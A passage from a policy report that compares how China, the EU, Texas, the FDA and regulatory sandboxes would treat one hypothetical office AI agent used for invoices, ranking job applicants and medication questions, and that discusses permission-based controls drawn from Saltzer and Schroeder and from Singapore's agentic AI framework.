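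Texas also has a sandbox, in the same Act as its seven AI bans. A state department can let a company test a system for up to 36 months without a licence it would otherwise need. During that time, the attorney general and state agencies may not punish the company for breaking rules they have waived, but they can't waive the bans. Since Texas puts few duties on AI, the sandbox should matter most to companies restricted by older laws, such as those on medical licensing.

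### Evidence from British finance

The best-studied sandbox is for financial companies. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened it in 2016 and offers advice, limited authorisations and waivers. By the authority's count, 146 firms applied in the first two rounds. It accepted 50, and 41 of those tested a product.

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, examined whether the scheme helped firms raise money. They compared entrants' funding before and after joining with that of firms that did not take part. Entrants raised about 15 per cent more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by 50 per cent. They attributed this partly to lower regulatory costs and partly to investors knowing more about the firms.

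This is good evidence that a sandbox helps the companies inside it, but weaker evidence that the supervision made them better, because the authority chose applicants it found promising and a comparison with outsiders can't fully correct for that. Investors may just have treated selection as a mark of quality. Utah tries to prevent this by stating in each agreement that it does not endorse the product, and Nolla's advertising must not imply otherwise. But Nolla is allowed to mention its agreement truthfully, and many patients will probably take that to mean the state has approved the product.

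Funding also doesn't show that customers were better off. For prescribing AI, the useful figures would be hospital visits, missed side effects and the number of patients who stayed on their medicine, compared with the same figures for similar patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions. Doctronic's monthly reports must include complaints, known adverse outcomes and how often the AI and doctors agreed. The office planned to add public health outcomes later, but even those will be hard to interpret without a comparison group.

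The number of places is a more basic limit. Britain accepted about a third of its first applicants, Spain took 12 projects, and Utah has named seven companies since late 2024. Clinicians, lawyers and officials revise each agreement several times, so a state can't easily issue hundreds. A company with a place can spend up to three years gaining customers and data while its competitors wait. Publishing the agreements, as Utah does, at least lets competitors copy the safeguards and ask for the same terms.

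### Agents and the sandbox plan

Doctronic's application describes its product as a "multi-agent" system, so agents can fit within a sandbox. This one fits because its job is narrow. It may renew a prescription for a listed drug or refuse, and it must pass the case to a doctor if the patient's identity does not match, the information conflicts or the patient's condition seems to be getting worse. Ordinary software can check some of these rules, such as whether a drug is on the list.

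An agent that does "most office work" is much harder to describe in a plan. The company could list the agent's permitted actions instead of its uses: which accounts it may open, how much it may spend, how many customers it may deal with and when it must stop. That would limit the damage from a trial. But a rule that the agent must hand over any task outside the plan would work only if the agent could recognise such tasks, which is one of the abilities being tested.

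The statistics would also stop being informative. Doctors can learn something from 250 renewals in one group of medicines because the cases are similar. An agent's first 250 errands might include 80 letters, 60 bookings and a single attempt to dismiss an employee. A clean record on the letters would be almost no evidence of how well the agent handles dismissals, and replacing the underlying model halfway through would weaken even the evidence about letters.

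The European Commission's proposal for the AI Omnibus included an EU-level sandbox, run by its AI Office, for products whose maker also built the underlying model. The AI Office would be better placed than a small national authority to examine a general-purpose agent, because it also supervises the model. It would still have to decide what a test of the agent should show. The most practical approach is probably to test one job at a time, as Utah has done, and to let the agent do only the jobs for which it has a track record.

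## One agent under every set of rules

Suppose the company that manages rented flats has 40 employees and buys an office agent to answer routine email and pay invoices. The supplier, a small software firm, built the agent on another company's general-purpose model. Three months later, with nothing new installed, a manager asks the agent to rank 80 applicants for a caretaker's job and then tells the staff that they may ask it about their medication.

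The supplier's contract, manual and advertising all say the agent is for email, invoices and scheduling, and all exclude the high-risk uses in the EU AI Act. The housing company could be in China, the EU or Texas. In Texas, federal law would also apply to it, including the FDA's rules on medical products.

### Email and invoices

The company can start on this task in all three places without asking a regulator. China would even officially encourage it, since the 2026 opinions on agents, as translated by Geopolitechs, name office work and bill payment among the services that agents should improve. The supplier must complete a filing or registration before offering the agent to the public, but the housing company does not have to.

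In the EU, the agent stays off the high-risk list because its supplier consistently excludes high-risk uses. When it emails a plumber about a burst pipe, it must still say that the email comes from AI. Texas does not require private companies to disclose this. The FDA does not regulate the agent's work on invoices, and a regulatory sandbox would have no rule to relax for it.

If the agent pays $4,000 to the wrong plumber, who bears the loss depends on the company's contracts, its bank and ordinary civil law, not on any of these AI rules. Making payments is probably the task most likely to cost the company money, but the AI rules regulate it very lightly.

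### Ranking 80 applicants

The manager's request changes the housing company's legal position under the EU AI Act, which lists ranking job applicants as a high-risk use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft guidelines as placing the burden on whoever directs a multi-purpose system to such a use. Once the high-risk duties apply, on 2 December 2027, the company would become the provider of a recruitment system, just as it would become a provider if it used a chatbot to score tenants' credit. The duties are too much work for one vacancy, so the company would do better to read the applications itself.

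The supplier would face little risk, because foreseeable misuse is not by itself part of the agent's intended purpose, as Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) points out.

If a careless supplier had advertised the agent for every office task, it would be the provider of a high-risk system from the day of sale, and the housing company would be only a deployer, with fewer duties. A small customer can therefore end up with more legal work because its supplier wrote better exclusions. This is defensible, because the customer chose the use, but few managers would expect it. The European Commission suggests that providers in doubt ask its AI Act service desk or the national authorities, and a company about to become a provider by accident has good reason to do so.

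The starting date also matters, because the Act exempts older systems. A company that began ranking applicants in November 2027 might be able to continue without the new duties, while one that began in January 2028 would have to meet them at once. The earlier company could lose its exemption, depending on how regulators treated the supplier's later model updates.

Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists no comparable entry for recruitment among China's AI rules. The human resources scenario in the opinions on agents covers promoting employment, training workers and handling labour disputes and unpaid wages, but does not mention choosing staff for an employer. Because the scenarios are meant to encourage uses of agents, the omission does not forbid the manager's request, though the law on personal information still requires automated decisions to be fair and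 transparent. The answer could change if regulators decided that recruitment was a sensitive sector.

In Texas, as with the Dallas hiring tool, the answer depends on whether anyone intends to discriminate, and the supplier is not liable for the manager's misuse. The Texas *Business and Commerce Code* also rules out civil penalties for undeployed systems, so a manager who planned a discriminatory ranking but dropped the plan before deploying the system would owe no civil penalty.

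No approval scheme described so far covers hiring tools. Under Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal, the company would need a licensed system. An EU sandbox could admit the company as a provider, but would be unlikely to do so for a single vacancy. Utah would have no licensing rule to waive.

### Questions about medication

One employee might ask the agent what the leaflet says about storing a medicine, and another might ask whether ibuprofen is safe with the blood thinner they take. The agent would answer both in the same chat window, but a wrong answer to the second could lead to serious bleeding.

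Under the FDA's guidance, the second answer appears to need clearance, but it is unclear who would apply for it. The supplier has excluded medical uses, and the housing company does not make or sell software. The FDA has not acted against ChatGPT Health and is unlikely to pursue a housing company first, though it would have a much stronger case if the supplier started advertising a medicines helper. For now, the FDA's positive list has almost no practical effect on this agent.

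Texas's AI law adds little. Its disclosure duty in health care covers only services provided by licensed, registered or certified individuals, so it does not apply to a manager who lets colleagues consult an office agent.

The EU's Annex III does not list advice to employees about medicines. The agent could still be high-risk as a product if it were a medical device that needed outside assessment, which would depend largely on whether someone intended it for a medical purpose. In China, the agencies want gradual development of agents for consultation before diagnosis. Health care is an obvious candidate for the "sensitive sectors" in which regulators are to determine scenarios, but the opinions do not make clear whether an informal helper in an office would count.

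A Utah agreement would suit this task best. It could name the medicines, require a clinician to check early answers and exclude dangerous combinations. But the supplier would have to apply for it, and Utah could not waive federal law.

The table gives the results for all three tasks. "Approval" means the FDA's rules. The EU entries for ranking show the results once the high-risk duties have begun.

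| Task | Rules | Allowed? | What must come first | Who is responsible | When the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email and invoices | China | Yes | Filing or registration, if the agent is on offer to the public | Supplier for the filing; company for what it authorises | Regulators treat payments as sensitive |
| Email and invoices | EU | Yes | A notice that the sender is AI | Mainly the supplier | The supplier promotes a high-risk use |
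| Email and invoices | Texas | Yes | Nothing | Company, under ordinary law | Someone intends a banned harm |
| Email and invoices | Approval | Yes | Nothing | Nobody under these rules | The agent gets a medical purpose |
| Email and invoices | Sandbox | No need for one | Nothing | Company, as usual | A law stands in the way |
| Ranking applicants | China | Yes | Fair and transparent handling of personal data | Company | Regulators treat recruitment as sensitive |
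| Ranking applicants | EU | Yes, with duties | Risk management, tests, documents, registration, oversight | Company, as the new provider | The manager makes the request |
| Ranking applicants | Texas | Yes, unless discrimination is intended | Nothing | Whoever has the intent | The motive changes |
| Ranking applicants | Approval | Yes | Nothing at present | Nobody under these rules | Lawmakers adopt licensing |
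| Ranking applicants | Sandbox | EU: possible; Utah: no need | EU: an application and an agreed plan | Company | The trial ends |
| Medication questions | China | Unclear | Possibly filing and tests | Supplier or company | Regulators determine the scenarios |
| Medication questions | EU | Usually, unless it is a medical device | Outside assessment for some devices | Whoever gives it a medical purpose | Someone presents it as medical |
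| Medication questions | Texas | Yes under state AI law | Nothing for an ordinary employer | Company, under ordinary law | A licensed provider uses it for care |
| Medication questions | Approval | Doubtful | Clearance, if it is a device | Whoever supplies it for that use | A maker claims or designs in a medical use |
| Medication questions | Sandbox | Utah: only for a named product | A contract, with a licensing agency's signature if its rules are waived | Supplier | The contract ends or the office cancels it |

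People in the office would not notice most of the events in the last column. The manager who asks for a ranking sees the same text box as the day before. An employee can also ask about ibuprofen without a manager's permission, and then the company may not know that its agent has a new use.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Thing listed | Default | Effect of an entry | Time to change the list | Agents |
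|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: scenario catalogues | Uses | Other laws decide | None in law, but sometimes access to public money | An office can publish a new batch at any time | 19 scenarios promote them |
| China: filing | Services for the public | No launch without filing | The service may open | One filing at a time | Some phone assistants are on file |
| China: humanlike services | Uses and effects on people | Allowed | A ban or duties | About 7 months from draft to force | Covered if they offer sustained emotional interaction |
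| EU: banned practices | Techniques with a purpose, place or effect | Allowed under this list | A ban | 11 months after Grok, about 3 years after Spain's scandal | No separate rule |
| EU: Annex III | Uses in eight areas | No high-risk duties | Duties | No known amendment by the Commission yet | Linked agents can count as one system |
| Texas | Mostly intended harms | Allowed | A ban | About 30 months on the last timetable | No separate rule |
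| FDA | One product for one medical use | No sale without authorisation, with exceptions | Permission on conditions | 2.8 months for UpDoc, plus preparation | Suitable for narrow jobs |
| Utah's sandbox | One company's product | Ordinary law applies | Relief from named rules | A written amendment to the contract | Suitable for narrow jobs |

Regimes that require approval or filing in advance list products or services. Regimes that list uses mostly don't restrict unlisted ones. A regulator can identify a product's maker and block its sale, but to stop an unlisted use it would have to monitor the housing company's staff.

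The FDA's default also applies only within medicine, so someone has to decide what counts as medicine. That is easy for an X-ray program but harder for an office agent, which can address a medical question in one sentence and return to invoices in the next.

### What the delays imply

The comparison of the two defaults in the opening section used invented delays. The cases supply some real ones, along with a projection for Texas. If the other figures stay the same, a positive list costs less once the share of harmful uses exceeds

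h* = G·t_a / (G·t_a + L·t_b),

with the same invented monthly gain (G = 10) and loss (L = 100), and with t_a and t_b for the months that an approval and a ban take. The approval times below are UpDoc's 2.8 months, and the same with an assumed nine months of preparation added.

| Time needed for a ban | h* with approval in 2.8 months | h* with approval in 11.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months: China's companion rules, from draft to force | 3.8% | 14.4% |
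| 11 months: the EU's nudifier ban, counted from Grok | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| 30 months: Texas, for a harm noticed in July 2025 | 0.9% | 3.8% |
| 36 months: the EU's ban, counted from the Spanish scandal | 0.8% | 3.2% |

If one unlisted use in twenty is harmful, as the original example assumed, the positive list costs less in six of the eight combinations. The delays therefore tip the comparison slightly towards requiring permission. If one use in a hundred is harmful, the positive list costs less in only two. If the share stays at one in twenty but a harmful use costs 50 a month instead of 100, the positive list costs less in three.

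Nobody has measured what share of unlisted uses is harmful, and it must vary greatly between fields. For sorting office email, it could be far below 1 per cent. If so, requiring a permit would not be justified even in Texas, where the legislature is slow. The share is probably much higher for medication advice, and some of the harm is permanent.

The delays also measure different things. The Chinese count starts when officials published a draft, after they had already noticed a problem, while the Spanish count starts with the harm. UpDoc's 2.8 months would be far too low an estimate for an agency that had to approve every new office use.

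Better reporting would shorten the time before a ban, because officials would learn of harm sooner. From 2 December 2027, the EU will require reports of serious incidents with the high-risk systems covered by Annex III, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. But for uses on no list, regulators will still have to rely mostly on complaints, journalists and researchers.

### Listing actions instead of uses

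A company could avoid some of these problems by listing what its agent may do, such as reading a folder or making a payment, and leaving out what the work is for. The idea is much older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave eight design principles for protecting stored information from unauthorised use, including "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Saltzer and Schroeder credited E. Glaser with suggesting this principle in 1965. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, later used the page containing it in a computer security course.

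Under this principle a program can open nothing until someone grants it access. Saltzer and Schroeder gave two reasons. The designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some of the files, and it is safer if those stay closed. People also notice sooner when access is wrongly withheld than when it is wrongly allowed. If an administrator forgets to give the housing company's agent access to the invoice folder, the agent can't pay anyone and somebody complains that morning. If the administrator listed forbidden folders instead and forgot the personnel files, the agent would work perfectly, and the mistake could go unnoticed for years.

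This is a good argument for positive lists inside a company, but a weaker one for laws. The administrator can correct a mistaken refusal in minutes, whereas a regulator may need months. A person locked out by a computer also knows what is missing, but when a law holds back a useful product, most of the people who would have benefited never hear of it.

Two of the other principles also suit agents. "Least privilege" means giving each program only the access its job requires, which limits the damage from an accident. "Separation of privilege" means requiring two keys for some acts, as banks do for safe-deposit boxes. For example, the housing company could let the agent prepare a large payment but require a manager to release it.

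### Singapore's framework

Singapore has turned similar ideas into guidance for any organisation that deploys agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January. The framework describes how organisations should set their own limits on agents, whereas under China's policy ministries name the scenarios.

An organisation should give an agent only the tools and data its task requires. IMDA's example is a coding assistant, which may not need web search if it already has up-to-date documentation. It also matters whether an agent can change data or only read it. The housing company's agent needs to read the list of approved plumbers, but if it can also edit the list, a mistaken or malicious invoice could lead it to add a new payee. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's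 digital ministry (MDDI), also mentions controlling access to "whitelisted services".

As a rule of thumb, no user should be able to give an agent more authority than the user has. A receptionist who can't see salaries, for example, could not have the agent look them up. This rule would not stop the agent from ranking applicants for a manager, however, because the manager is entitled to read their CVs.

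The framework also calls for human approval at important points. Applied to the housing company, its four kinds of checkpoint could look like this:

- *High-stakes actions:* editing tenants' sensitive data.
- *Irreversible actions:* paying an invoice, permanently deleting a file or sending an email.
- *Unusual behaviour:* opening a database that has nothing to do with the agent's work.
- *Limits set by a user:* any purchase above $200.

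A literal reading would require approval for every email, which would defeat the purpose of buying the agent. If it sent 300 messages a day and a person spent 30 seconds on each, the checks would take two and a half hours. IMDA acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. The company could reasonably limit approval to messages that go to new recipients, make promises or concern money. IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests and regular audits of approvers, because people tend to trust a system that has worked well before.

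Responsibility stays with the organisation that deploys the agent and the people who oversee it. IMDA suggests dividing the work as follows.

| Who | What they answer for |
|---|---|
| Leaders | Permitted uses, limits on data, and how staff report problems |
| Product teams | Design, testing, monitoring and teaching users |
| Security teams | Basic protections and regular attempts to find weaknesses |
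| Users | Following the company's policy, training and reporting faults |

In a company of 40, one office manager might be the leader, the product team and a user. The supplier would then have to take on many of the remaining duties, so the contract matters. IMDA advises checking that it covers security, performance and data protection, and limiting the agent's uses if it does not. An update to the framework on 20 May added case studies and advice on third-party agents, among other things, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

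The framework still considers uses as well as actions. An organisation starts by choosing suitable uses, and its leaders define which ones they permit. If the housing company's leaders had approved only email and invoices, the manager's request to rank applicants would have broken company policy in any country. A private positive list like this is easy to change, because the leaders can approve a harmless new use the same day. Its weakness is that the manager who wants the shortcut may also write the list.

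### When permitted actions add up to hiring

The main difficulty with listing actions is that an agent can combine permitted actions into a use that nobody approved. The housing company had a sensible reason for allowing each of these actions.

| Permitted action | Why the company allowed it | What it does in recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Read email and attachments | To find invoices | Opens 80 CVs |
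| Extract facts from documents | To get amounts and due dates | Lists each applicant's experience |
| Score and sort items | To put urgent messages first | Ranks the applicants |
| Send email | To confirm appointments | Invites five people to interview |

No single row amounts to a hiring decision, and the agent has stayed within its permissions throughout. IMDA names hiring decisions as an example of where agents can act unfairly, but a checkpoint before sending email would not reveal a biased ranking. The manager sees five polite invitations and approves them. The other 75 applicants, whom such a ranking would harm, receive no message at that stage, so the manager has nothing to approve.

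A company can fairly easily limit how much an agent's payments add up to. A $500 limit on each payment would still allow ten such payments in a day, so the company also limits the daily total. Hiring has no equivalent numerical limit. An agent could use the same reading, scoring and emailing to sort tenants' complaints or roofers' quotes, and only the purpose distinguishes those tasks from hiring.

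The EU's draft guidelines address this by making the overall purpose the test, whether or not a person approves the result. This is a convincing answer to the problem of the 75 applicants, but it brings back a list of uses.

An action list can still make a change of use visible. Suppose the company has applications sent to a separate mailbox that the agent can't open. The manager then has to request access before the agent can rank applicants, and whoever handles the request can ask what it is for. In the EU, the company could find out at that point that it was about to become a provider. The safeguard depends on the company having already sorted its data by purpose, which a small firm with one shared inbox may not have done.

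It also depends on the agent having narrow tools. IMDA warns that an agent with control of a computer and browser can do anything a person could do with them. A single entry on the list, "use the browser", would permit almost every office task.

Medication questions are even harder to block. The agent can wrongly tell someone that ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner without opening a new folder, making a payment or messaging an outsider. It only has to answer a question, as it already does all day about invoices and holidays. To stop it, the company would need a rule about use that limits the subjects the agent may discuss.
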